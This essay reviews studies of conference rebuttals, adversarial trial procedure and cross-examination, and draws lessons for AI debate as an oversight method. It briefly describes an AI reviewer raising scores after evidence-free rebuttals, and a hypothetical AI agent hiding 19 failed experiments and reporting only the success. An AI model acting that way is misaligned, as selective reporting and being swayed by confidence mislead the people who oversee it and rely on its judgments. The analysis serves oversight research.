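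This series cannot be extended to the 2026 conference. In November 2025, ICLR learned of a software bug that exposed the names of its anonymous reviewers. Outsiders had harassed some reviewers and offered them bribes, and people may have been exploiting the bug since the discussion began. The organisers restored every review and score to its state before the discussion and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR (2026) later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. That suggests area chairs can manage without revised scores, but it is little evidence of how they would manage without rebuttals, because the new area chairs read them.

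### How many changes the rebuttal causes

Reviewers see the other reviews at about the same time as the rebuttal, so a score change after a rebuttal may not be a response to it. *Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that reviewers changed 8% of scores for ACL 2018 papers whose authors sent no rebuttal, compared with 13% at the conference as a whole. It infers that about half of all changes had a cause other than the rebuttal.

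At ICLR 2022, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers raised their scores only 2.8% of the time when authors didn't reply to the review. When authors did reply, the figure works out at about 23%. But authors tend not to reply when their scores are too low for acceptance, and reviewers seldom raise those scores enough to change the outcome. At ACL, the article found no significant difference between papers with and without a rebuttal once it compared papers with similar initial scores. Neither comparison can replace an experiment that randomly assigns which authors may reply.

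The article also estimates that about 1% of submissions to ACL 2018 and 3.7% of submissions to CHI 2020 were accepted because of a rebuttal. These figures are probably too low, because the article counts a rebuttal as effective only if at least one reviewer raises a score away from the initial average, on the theory that any reviewer who moves toward the average is just following the others. But if three reviewers like a paper and the fourth has misread it, a rebuttal that clears up the misreading will move the fourth reviewer toward the average, so the definition excludes it even though this is the sort of case rebuttals are for.

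At ACL, 100 accepted papers had a rebuttal and a rise in their original reviewers' average score. The rule about moving away from the average excluded 64 of them and other rules excluded 12, leaving 24. Some of the 100 would have been accepted anyway, so rebuttals probably rescued between 1% and 6% of the 1,545 submissions by raising their scores.

### What predicts a changed score

Gao and colleagues built statistical models to predict whether an ACL reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They measured accuracy with F1, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing "no change" scored 0.30. A model given only the reviewers' initial scores reached 0.53, while one given only features of the author's reply, such as its length, politeness and specificity, reached 0.34. A model given both reached 0.54, so the reply features added very little to the initial scores' predictive power.

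The best predictor of a score change was the gap between a reviewer's own score and the average of the others, and reviewers tended to move toward that average. The content of the reply mattered somewhat more for borderline papers, where reviewers more often raised their scores after specific replies that addressed their own points.

Later studies of ICLR had similar results. Given one review whose score rose and one whose score didn't, Huang and colleagues' model correctly identified the one that rose 77.0% of the time, using reviewers' scores and how they compared. Adding the text of the reply, the authors' tactics and facts about the paper improved this only to 77.4%. Kargaran and colleagues found that the reviewer's own initial score predicted changes best, followed by the other reviewers' scores. The initial score is predictive partly because a high score, such as 8, has little room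 to rise. Replies that offered evidence were associated with raised scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones, but both estimates were imprecise.

It is easier to say what makes a reply good than what effect it has. Gao and colleagues rated replies to about 300 criticisms. The strong replies gave numbers, pointed to particular lines of the paper and often disagreed with the reviewer, explaining why a request was unreasonable or beyond the scope of the work. The weak ones, usually polite, accepted the criticism and promised to deal with it later. But reviewers were more likely to lower a score after a rude reply, even though rudeness has no bearing on whether a paper is sound.

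### Conformity or correction

Gao and colleagues attribute the movement toward the average to conformity, the wish to agree with a group, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers were correcting mistakes. A reviewer who gives a paper 3 when everyone else gives it 6 is more likely than the others to have misunderstood something, so a good rebuttal is more likely to change that reviewer's score.

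A 2019 experiment cited by Liu and colleagues provides some direct evidence of social influence. Researchers showed reviewers made-up scores attributed to other reviewers, and 47% of the real reviewers changed their own scores. The made-up scores contained no information about the work, so these changes cannot have been corrections. The reviewers may still have been acting rationally, since they believed the scores came from colleagues who had read the same material.

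At ICLR, disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after rebuttals. It fell by more than 40% for papers later chosen for talks and by 6% to 7% for rejected papers. Area chairs often ask reviewers to reach a consensus, so some of the drop comes from reviewers following that request.

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if they agree on the right answer. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study that checked for this without a known right answer. Pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care and then discussed their assessments. If discussion had led each pair toward the truth, different pairs would have ended up closer to one another. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. A conference could test rebuttals in the same way, by giving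 the same paper and rebuttal to two groups of reviewers that have no contact with each other.

### A test of anchoring

Authors often suspect that reviewers keep their scores because they stick too closely to their first impression. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to adjust an initial estimate too little after learning more. Conference records can't show whether reviewers do this, because nobody knows how much a given rebuttal should have changed their scores, so Liu and colleagues designed a trial in which they would know.

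They recruited 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, and asked each to review the same short paper in a half-hour video call. The paper, which Liu and colleagues had made up, described a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. They told participants that the study was about the use of animations in papers. The trial then went as follows:

1. The control group saw an animated graph of the paper's main result, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale.
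2. The experimental group saw only the first frame of the animation, in which the rating rose from 2.21 to 2.23. They scored the paper on this much weaker result.
3. The review form asked for comments on the animated figure. The experimental group answered that they hadn't seen one.
4. The experimenter pretended to be surprised, quietly switched on the animation and asked them to reload the page.
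5. They saw the full result and could revise their reviews.

After step 5, both groups had seen the same paper. If reviewers adjust fully to new information, the revised scores should be similar to the control group's. If they anchor, the revised scores should be lower. Liu and colleagues told reviewers that a technical fault had caused the missing animation. Otherwise, reviewers might have marked the paper down for the authors' carelessness, which would have looked like anchoring.

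| | First score | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The "evaluation" score measures how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, so it should respond most to the graph. Liu and colleagues compared the groups using a statistic called *A*, the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen experimental reviewer, counting ties as half. Anchoring would push *A* above 0.5. Neither the revised overall scores (*A* = 0.50, *p* = 0.61) nor the evaluation scores (*A* = 0.49) showed signs of anchoring.

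For the overall score, this null result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for *A* runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes 0.59, the value of *A* before any reviewer revised a score. So even if every reviewer had refused to change the overall score, this test would have found no significant anchoring at the 5% level. The scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had planned for, so a trial of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 points or more. The frozen graph had lowered overall scores by only about 0.5.

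The evaluation score is better evidence. Its interval, 0.38 to 0.59, excludes the initial value of 0.64, so we can rule out that reviewers ignored the correction, but not that they adjusted slightly too little. The 13 experimental reviewers who had little confidence in their own reviews gave revised overall scores that averaged about half a point lower than those of similar control reviewers, but that group is too small to support a conclusion.

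The trial also left out some reasons why a real reviewer might resist changing a score. Its reviewers had made no mistake, so they could change their scores without embarrassment. No colleague had read their first review, and no author was arguing with them. The trial therefore tests whether reviewers stick to a first impression, not whether people defend a criticism they have made in front of others.

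Only 15 of the 54 reviewers in the experimental group changed their overall scores, and the other 72% kept theirs, close to the share at ICLR. Yet the group's average rose most of the way to the control group's. If a correction justifies raising a score by only half a point, most reviewers who score in whole numbers have no reason to change theirs. A low rate of change is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are stubborn.

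### A test of who speaks first

After reading the rebuttal, reviewers usually discuss the paper among themselves. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2020 to test whether the group follows whoever speaks first. They picked 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed, favouring borderline ones, and split them at random into two halves. For one half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative to join. For the other half, they reversed the order.

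The requests worked well enough for a fair test. Reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given average scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale. If reviewers herded, the first group should have had a higher acceptance rate. Its rate was slightly lower, 21% against 25%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12). The 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a sizeable advantage for papers whose supporter speaks first is very unlikely. This null result is much more informative than the one for anchoring.

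The spread of scores within a paper still shrank by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score moved by only 0.01 points. Reviewers had also read the rebuttals by then, so this convergence reflects the combined effect of the rebuttals and the discussion. Speaking order may have mattered little because everyone had already written a review and could read the others'. A group that starts without written opinions might behave differently.

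### Scores without an answer key

We can't tell from ICLR's 2025 figures whether rebuttals made scores more or less accurate, because there are no correct scores to compare them with. Imagine 100 reviews, of which 60 have the right score and 40 are one step too low. After the rebuttals, reviewers raise 23 scores by one step. If they raise 20 of the low scores and 3 of the right ones, the number of right scores increases from 60 to 77. If they choose which scores to raise at random, they raise about 9 low scores and 14 right ones, and the number of right scores falls to 55. In both cases, the conference would record that 23% of scores were raised and 77% were unchanged.

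An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may have ignored a good reply or correctly rejected a bad one.

Reviewers may raise scores in return for promises that authors don't keep. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025, in which authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper during the rebuttal. They hadn't fulfilled about a quarter of these by the final version, and missing experiments were among the most common failures.

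Liu and colleagues' control group shows how reviewers judge the paper when they have the right information from the start. Their judgments don't establish how good the paper was, but they are the closest thing here to a correct answer. By that standard, the revised evaluation scores were about right.

### What carries over to AI debate

The same comparison would be useful in debate experiments that ask judges for an opinion before the debate begins. An experimenter could show other judges the full debate without asking for an initial opinion, and see whether the two groups reach different verdicts. If they do, asking for the initial opinion is affecting the result.

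Given the evidence on conformity, judges who decide a debate together should record their verdicts before they see one another's. Otherwise, their agreement will be weak evidence of who was right. Gao and colleagues propose a version of this for conferences, in which reviewers see the authors' reply but not the other reviews, and the area chair deals with any remaining disagreement.

The rates at which reviewers change their scores don't carry over to AI debate, because a debate judge has no criticism of its own to defend, and an experimenter can make an AI judge read every word. An AI judge may instead be persuaded too easily. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI reviewer raised its scores for 81% of papers after confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. In a debate, an opponent could point out the lack of evidence.

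## Does control by the parties bring better evidence before the judge?

Authors who write a rebuttal choose what evidence their reviewers see. Each party to an adversarial trial also chooses what evidence to present, but its opponent can present what it leaves out. It is hard to tell from real trials whether this informs a judge better than an official inquiry would, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which began in the early 1970s.

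### One presenter or two

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim that having two advocates keeps a judge from settling too early on a familiar theory. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaška, 1975) describes the experiment. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether someone who responded to an assault with force during a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. The experimenters biased half of the students toward a guilty verdict by first reading them a series of cases in which such force had usually been unlawful.

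All the judges then heard the same 50 statements of fact, 25 for each side. In the adversary version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements, and another at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all 50, still grouped by side.

The number of presenters made no significant difference for unbiased judges, but biased judges convicted more often when they heard a single presenter. The gap was largest partway through, when the judges had heard only the damaging statements.

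Fuller's explanation does not easily account for that timing, because the defence had not yet put its theory to the judge. Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in a review of Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice*, suggest instead that people discount what a prosecutor says because they expect it to be one-sided, but are less critical of someone who seems neutral. If so, part of the benefit of having two advocates comes from the judge knowing that they are advocates.

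Damaška accepted the results but argued that they had no bearing on which procedure finds the truth. The experimenters had given the judges established facts, not evidence whose reliability they had to assess, so the presentations were more like closing arguments than testimony. The judge was also passive in both versions, although the main feature of inquisitorial procedure is a judge who asks the questions. Because there were exactly 25 statements on each side, a small influence could decide the verdict. The effect might have disappeared in a less balanced case or under a strict standard of proof.

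His most damaging objection was that the case had no correct verdict. The biased judges who convicted may have been right. A procedure that makes judges less inclined to convict will reduce wrongful convictions, but it may increase total errors by acquitting more guilty people.

The judge's passivity matters less for AI debate than for courts. A listener who hears either one apparently neutral presenter or two partisans is a poor model of a German judge, but a fairly good model of someone choosing between two AI debaters and one AI adviser that summarises both sides. The lack of a correct answer matters equally in both settings.

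Damaška proposed an experiment that would have one:

1. Film a staged crime and list every fact that a viewer could observe.
2. Show the film to witnesses, and perhaps add a false witness.
3. Give some of the judges a bias about what usually happens in such cases.
4. Hold some trials in which lawyers prepare and question the witnesses before a passive judge, and others in which the judge does the questioning.
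5. Compare each judge's findings with the film.

This design would have measured what the 1972 experiment could not, including whether a biased judge does more harm when running the inquiry. As in AI debate experiments, the experimenters would know the answer and the judge would not.

### What partisans look for and what they pass on

The 1972 experiment gave both kinds of presenter the same facts. A year later, Lind and colleagues examined how lawyers find and select facts, to test Freedman's claim that opposed lawyers will find everything relevant. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case. In it, Adams and Zemp, two friends who gambled together, quarrelled in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

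The experiment had four steps:

1. The experimenters told half the students to win for a client, with pay that partly depended on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, with pay that did not depend on it.
2. They told each student which of the two roles the opposing lawyer had.
3. The students had five opportunities to buy facts with points. Each additional fact cost more than the last, and the students believed that unspent points would increase their pay.
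4. Each student chose which facts to send to the judge.

The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable. For neutral students, who had no client, "favourable" meant favourable to one designated party. The students worked in separate cubicles and did not know what their opponents had done, so the experiment tests how lawyers gather and select evidence, but not how they reply to each other.

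The table shows the average number of facts each student bought, combining the results for both kinds of opponent.

| Share of facts that were favourable | Partisan students | Neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Partisans worked harder than neutral students only when the facts were against their side. Lind and colleagues think that neutral students stopped when they felt sure of what had happened, while partisans stopped when they thought they had enough to win.

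Partisans sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Oddly, partisans sent slightly more unfavourable facts when they believed their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students wanted to win so badly that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. In line with this, students who overestimated how many facts were on their side tended to send more unfavourable ones.

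Later work makes this kind of mistake plausible. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019) reports that law students randomly assigned to sides in a classroom argument made predictions substantially biased toward their own side within 40 minutes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence as well as what they conclude from it. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that the students' behaviour was tactical, as when defence lawyers ask their own client about a criminal record so that the jury doesn't first hear about it from the prosecutor, which they often do.

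### How the weaker side's case came to look stronger

To estimate what a judge would have received from both lawyers, Lind and colleagues paired the students afterwards. Together, the two students in a pair had sent an average of 18 to 20 distinct facts. This number did not differ reliably between pairs of partisans, pairs of neutral lawyers and mixed pairs, so Freedman's prediction did not hold for the total amount of evidence.

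The balance of that evidence did differ. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the share of the evidence that favoured the partisan's side for mixed pairs, and the weaker side for the others.

| Lawyers | Judge receives, if they found 50–50 | Judge receives, if they found 25–75 | Judge receives, if they found 75–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 50–50 | 25–75 | (same as 25–75) |
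| Two partisans | 50–50 | 36–64 | (same as 25–75) |
| One partisan, one neutral | 60–40 | 33–67 | 88–12 |

A partisan facing a neutral lawyer always gained. When both lawyers were partisans, only the side with the weaker case gained.

The number of facts they bought explains why. Among students who expected a partisan opponent, those with 25% favourable facts bought an average of 27.5, and those with 75% favourable facts bought 17. If each sent only the favourable ones, the judge would receive about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, a balance of 35–65. The actual balance was almost exactly that. Had both bought the same number, it would have been the true 25–75. Two partisans who hide unfavourable facts can therefore still give a judge an accurate picture if they search equally hard.

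The 36–64 figure comes from only eight pairs, and the students in them may not have faced each other. Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that real lawyers would behave this way. Each student had only one case, but a busy lawyer with a bad case may settle it and spend the time on a better one. Then the weaker side would search less, and its case would look weaker than it was.

### When the shift corrects an error

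Lind and colleagues defend the shift as protection against sampling error, because the evidence lawyers find may not represent all the evidence there is. Suppose the full evidence is evenly balanced but the lawyers happen to find facts that split 25–75. Two neutral lawyers will pass this error on to the judge, while two partisans will reduce it. But if the full evidence also splits 25–75, the partisans mislead the judge by making the stronger side look weaker than it is, as Lind and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The partisans' 36% is closer to the truth than the neutral lawyers' 25% whenever the weaker side's true share is above 30.5%.

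Chance alone would rarely justify so large a correction. Suppose that every true share from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start and that lawyers find facts at random. After finding *k* favourable facts out of *n*, the best estimate of the true share is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The estimate is 33% if one fact out of four is favourable, and 27% if five out of 20 are. The students typically bought about 20 facts, so a correction from 25% to 27% would have been reasonable, but a correction to 36% was much too large.

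A bigger correction makes sense if the search was skewed from the start, for example because the police gathered evidence only against their first suspect. A determined defence lawyer could then make the evidence more balanced by looking where the police had not. The students couldn't do this, because the experimenters kept the share of favourable facts at 25% however long they searched. A partisan who bought 27 facts and found only seven helpful ones had learned that the case was probably weak. The judge saw the seven facts but not how much searching they had taken.

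Lind and colleagues report no verdicts, so we don't know whether the shift would have changed any. A judge who favours whichever side has more evidence would decide the same way at 36–64 as at 25–75. The shift matters more if the strength of the evidence counts, as it does in a criminal trial with a high standard of proof, or in a debate where the judge has to state a probability. Zywicki points out in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* that if extra evidence makes a case look less weak but the case still loses, the effort of finding that evidence may have been wasted.

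Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, in *Adversarial Decision Making*, reach a similar result in a mathematical model where the parties offer competing interpretations of the evidence instead of selecting facts. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The court's decisions are biased toward the party with the less likely interpretation. The bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits.

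Extra effort may not have the same effect in AI debate. In most debate experiments, both sides have equal word limits, so the side with the weaker case can't submit more material. It could still search harder in private if the rules let it think for longer. An experimenter could prevent this by giving both sides the same computing budget, but would also lose the protection against a skewed first impression.

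### When one party has a secret

Lind and colleagues sold facts to every student on the same terms, so nobody had a secret. In real disputes, one party often knows something damaging that the other doesn't. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek examined such disputes in an experiment published in 2000, in which a "referee" decided between two parties. They called the party who deserved to win Mr Right and the other Mr Wrong, and gave Mr Wrong a hidden fact that would discredit his case.

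In the adversarial version, the parties controlled how the facts were presented, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses, which made the referee as active as Damaška had wanted a judge to be. The experimenters knew who deserved to win.

| What Mr Right knows | Procedure that revealed more and decided more accurately |
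|---|---|
| Nothing about the hidden fact | Inquisitorial |
| A clue to what it is | Adversarial |

The clue presumably told Mr Right what to ask about. Without it, he had a motive to expose Mr Wrong but did not know where to start, and the passive referee could not take over. Milgrom and Roberts's proof requires both parties to hold all the evidence, but an opponent with a good idea of what is missing may be enough.

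Zywicki cites this experiment for the conclusion that the better procedure depends on who knows what. He also writes that adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information, citing Lind and colleagues. Their experiment cannot support that claim because it contained no private information. When Block and his co-authors tested private information, adversarial procedure did worse unless the opponent had a clue to it.

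The participants were people, so we can only infer what these results mean for AI debate. Two copies of one model have the same training, so each can often guess what the other is leaving out. If one copy cites a famous experiment, for example, the other probably knows that later researchers failed to repeat it. This is like giving Mr Right a clue, and it suggests that debate between copies should be good at exposing the omission of things the model learned in training.

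AI debate should be worse at exposing what one debater learned alone. Suppose an AI agent runs 20 experiments, 19 of which fail, and reports only the one that worked. Another copy of the agent that reads the report may suspect failures but cannot say what they were. This is closer to the case in which Mr Right knew nothing, where a judge who could investigate did better. Debates about a short story that both debaters have read don't test this, because neither debater has evidence that the other lacks.

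### When nothing decisive comes out

In some cases the hidden fact never came out, and the referee had to decide without it. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used these cases to test the prediction from Shin's model that an arbitrator will count a lack of proof against the better-informed party. The participants did not reason this way, and inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases, contrary to the prediction.

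Shin's advantage for adversarial procedure depends heavily on this inference. In the earlier example, where a claimant can prove 80% of true claims and a defendant can disprove 40% of false ones, an arbitrator who draws the inference is right in 90% of cases. An arbitrator who instead tosses a coin when neither side proves anything is right on 90% of the true claims (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) but only 70% of the false ones (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 80% overall. The investigating arbitrator in the same example is also right in 80% of cases, so adversarial procedure has no advantage there without the inference.

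Adversarial deciders in the experiment were also more likely to split the money equally. Dewatripont and Tirole's model had predicted such moderate outcomes. One of the parties deserved to win, so an equal split gave half the money to the wrong person.

A debate judge would make the same mistake by stating a probability of 50% whenever neither side has produced a strong argument. If one debater was much better placed to produce evidence and didn't, the judge should be less confident in that debater's answer. AI judges may draw this inference more readily than people do, but they would need to know what each debater could have found.

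### Spending on disputes and taking care to avoid them

Procedure can also affect what people do before they reach court. Economists tested a model based on Parisi's by having 234 people, mostly undergraduates in Lausanne, play a game about medical negligence. A "doctor" could pay for careful treatment, which reduced the chance of harming the "patient" from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient sued for 100 points, and both sides decided how much to spend on the case.

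The side in the right got a head start, which was added to its spending, and the side with the higher total won. A patient suing a careful doctor, for example, had to outspend the doctor by more than the head start to win. The head start was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. The larger number represented a judge whose own inquiry counted for more. In half of each session, the players could also settle before trial.

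| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent per side, no settlement possible | 53 | 41 |
| Points spent per side, after settlement failed | 75 | 51 |
| Careful doctors, no settlement possible | 45% | 56% |
| Careful doctors, settlement possible | 50% | 57% |
| Cases settled, when possible | 51% | 44% |

The inquisitorial version saved money, but less than theory predicted. In theory, players would spend an average of 40 points in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one. The inquisitorial version may also have made doctors more careful, much as speakers may avoid false claims when someone will check them. But the evidence for this is weak, because the difference in care was not significant when the players could settle, or once the analysis allowed for what care cost each doctor.

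The side in the right won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is not evidence that such courts are more accurate, because the economists designed the game so that the head start always went to the side in the right. Nobody gathered any evidence, and the judge could not form a mistaken theory of the case. The experiment shows how people respond to a court whose own inquiry is reliable, but not whether real inquiries are reliable.

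The adversarial version produced more accurate verdicts than the model predicted, because patients suing a careful doctor spent less than expected. In theory, they should have spent more than patients suing a careless doctor, to overcome their disadvantage. They spent about 13 points less, perhaps because some were reluctant to fight for money they didn't deserve.

### Why comparing countries settles little

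It might seem simpler to compare the courts of Germany and the United States directly. One difficulty is that the courts hear different selections of cases. Kobayashi and Parker (2000), in *Civil Procedure*, explain why with a standard model of settlement. Let *P*₁ be the claimant's estimate of the chance that the claimant will win, and *P*₂ the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If *D* is the amount at stake and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two sides' costs of going to trial, they go to trial only if

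(*P*₁ − *P*₂)*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂

Suppose $100,000 is at stake. If a trial costs each side $15,000, they will settle unless the claimant rates its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If it costs each side $5,000, a gap of just over 10 points is enough for them to go to trial. The parties are less likely to disagree widely about a clear case, so the expensive system will probably try a larger proportion of difficult ones. Its judges could then make more mistakes per trial even if they were just as good at finding the truth. The Lausanne game is a small example, since players settled more often under the version that made trials more expensive.

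Comparing how often claimants win has the same problem. In the model Kobayashi and Parker describe, disputes close to the line between winning and losing are more likely to go to trial. If the parties predict outcomes accurately, claimants win about half of the cases tried, whatever share of all disputes they deserve to win. Researchers have generally rejected the 50% figure but found support for the broader prediction that tried cases are unrepresentative.

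The other difficulty is that nobody has an independent record of what happened. Damaška thought this made it practically impossible to measure the accuracy of real courts, so he proposed using a film. Even Tullock, who wanted America to adopt inquisitorial procedure, admitted that his belief that European courts were more accurate was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics. Zywicki, who quotes him, thinks adversarial procedure costs more and that its defenders should have to show that it prevents enough errors to justify the expense, which he doesn't think they have clearly done.

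Even with a reliable measure of accuracy, comparing the countries wouldn't isolate the effect of party control, because they differ in many other ways. American courts use juries more and exclude more kinds of evidence. Damaška guessed that continental courts receive somewhat more information in total, though it may be less reliable. Real courts also mix the two procedures, so they differ less in party control than the laboratory versions do. Diamond and Zeisel think the best procedure may lie between the two extremes that the experimenters compared.

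## Does cross-examination expose falsehood?

An opponent who suspects that a witness is hiding something can question them in front of the judge. Wigmore thought cross-examination was the best way ever invented to discover the truth, but he remarked that people seldom reflect on why it works. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) offer a theory in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, and their conclusions are much less favourable than his.

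### A lawyer who chooses the questions

Their model has a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge who must decide which of them is right:

1. Both parties search for evidence. Searching harder costs more and makes success more likely.
2. There is always one piece of evidence, which usually points the right way. Sometimes there is also a second piece, which settles the matter.
3. Each party decides what to show the judge. It can withhold evidence but cannot forge any.
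4. If the plaintiff shows only a favourable first piece and the defendant shows nothing, the defendant's lawyer can cross-examine the plaintiff, to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding a second piece.
5. The judge gives a verdict, knowing that the lawyer chose the questions in order to win.

Questioning can make some honest plaintiffs seem evasive and fail to expose some dishonest ones. Harsher questions make more plaintiffs seem evasive, including more of the honest ones. If too many honest plaintiffs seemed evasive, the judge would stop counting it against them, so the lawyer chooses the harshest questions that will still sway the judge. At that point, a plaintiff who seems evasive is as likely to deserve to win as to lose, so ruling against such plaintiffs is no more accurate than ruling for them.

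As an invented example, suppose 100 witnesses give testimony that favours their own side, and 30 of them are hiding a fact that would reverse the verdict. If the judge believes every witness, the judge makes 30 errors. Now suppose that 24 of the dishonest witnesses and 24 of the honest ones fail cross-examination, and the judge rules against all 48. The judge still makes 30 errors, because 24 honest witnesses lose and 6 dishonest ones win. But 24 of those errors now hurt the side that called the witness, whereas all 30 favoured it before.

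Here the exchange corrects 80% of the judge's wrong judgments (24 of 30) and overturns about 34% of the right ones (24 of 70). When a judge starts at 70% accuracy, an exchange helps only if the correction rate is more than 7/3 times the overturning rate. Here it is exactly 7/3 times, so accuracy stays at 70%. A lawyer who wants to win has a reason to push the questioning to just this point, where it no longer improves accuracy.

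### What re-examination repairs

A skilled cross-examiner stops before the witness can explain an awkward answer. In re-examination, the witness's own lawyer can ask for the explanation. Suppose this restores the judge's trust in 16 of the honest witnesses who failed cross-examination and 4 of the dishonest ones. The judge then still distrusts 8 honest witnesses and trusts 10 dishonest ones, making 18 errors instead of 30.

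Re-examination by the witness's lawyer helps, even though that lawyer also wants to win, because the judge will change a verdict about a group of witnesses only if most of them are probably honest. When re-examination changes the verdict, it therefore removes more errors than it adds. Fluet and Lanzi show that a cross-examiner who expects re-examination will choose less harsh questions from the start, and that the outcome is the same as if a neutral judge had done the questioning with the same tools.

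All this takes the evidence as given, but the prospect of questioning also makes both parties search less for it. The plaintiff searches less because evidence is less likely to win the case, and the defendant because they can attack the plaintiff's testimony instead of finding evidence against it. The table shows one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples.

| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross- and re-examination |
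|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Dishonest plaintiffs who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct verdicts | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. If the parties had kept searching for evidence as hard as without questioning, cross-examination alone would have left accuracy at 76.8%, and adding re-examination would have raised it to about 78%. But the parties search less hard when witnesses are questioned, which cancels about half of that gain. In a second example, where questioning more easily makes a witness look dishonest, the reduced searching cancels the whole gain, and accuracy with both kinds of questioning is 76.0%. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should either do without cross-examination or combine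 it with re-examination or a substitute, such as questions from the judge.

Plaintiffs in this model are no more candid when they expect to be questioned. They face no penalty for hiding evidence, so they hide it whenever it would hurt them.

In the main version of Fluet and Lanzi's model, a defendant's lawyer who knows that the plaintiff has hidden nothing still tries to make the judge think otherwise. A referee of the paper called this unethical and possibly illegal, so Fluet and Lanzi also consider lawyers who refuse to do it. Their conclusions about cross-examination and re-examination do not change.

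The model's more important assumption is that the judge is sophisticated and works out how often honest witnesses would fail. Block and Parker's participants did not draw even the simpler inference that a well-informed party with no proof probably has a weak case. If a judge took every failure as a sign of dishonesty, the lawyer would have no reason to hold back. In the example above, questions harsh enough to make all 100 witnesses fail would then produce 70 errors.

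### Witnesses who give up correct answers

In the model, plaintiffs know whether they are hiding something, and the only uncertainty is whether the judge can tell. Real witnesses can also be mistaken, or can withdraw a true statement under pressure.

In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey come closest to testing both effects at once. They coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in a first interview. Cross-examination was better than a second ordinary interview at getting the truth from children who had lied. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations. This fits the model, in which questioning harsh enough to catch liars also catches honest witnesses.

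Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and took their statements. About four weeks later, they were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who had been told that changing their answers on four points would help a fictitious client. 73% of the students changed at least one of the four answers, 14% changed three and nobody changed all four. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and their accuracy fell by 26%. The barrister cross-examined every witness, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall came from four weeks of forgetting.

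*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews a series of experiments on children that does include such comparisons. In the first (Zajac and Hayne, 2003), children aged five and six went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them four yes-or-no questions about it. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and another interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, the interviewer might suggest to a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that they had only said so because somebody told them to.

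Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Because most of their answers were right to begin with, their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A judge whom arguments sway equally in both directions loses accuracy for the same reason. Children aged nine and ten did better because they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell too.

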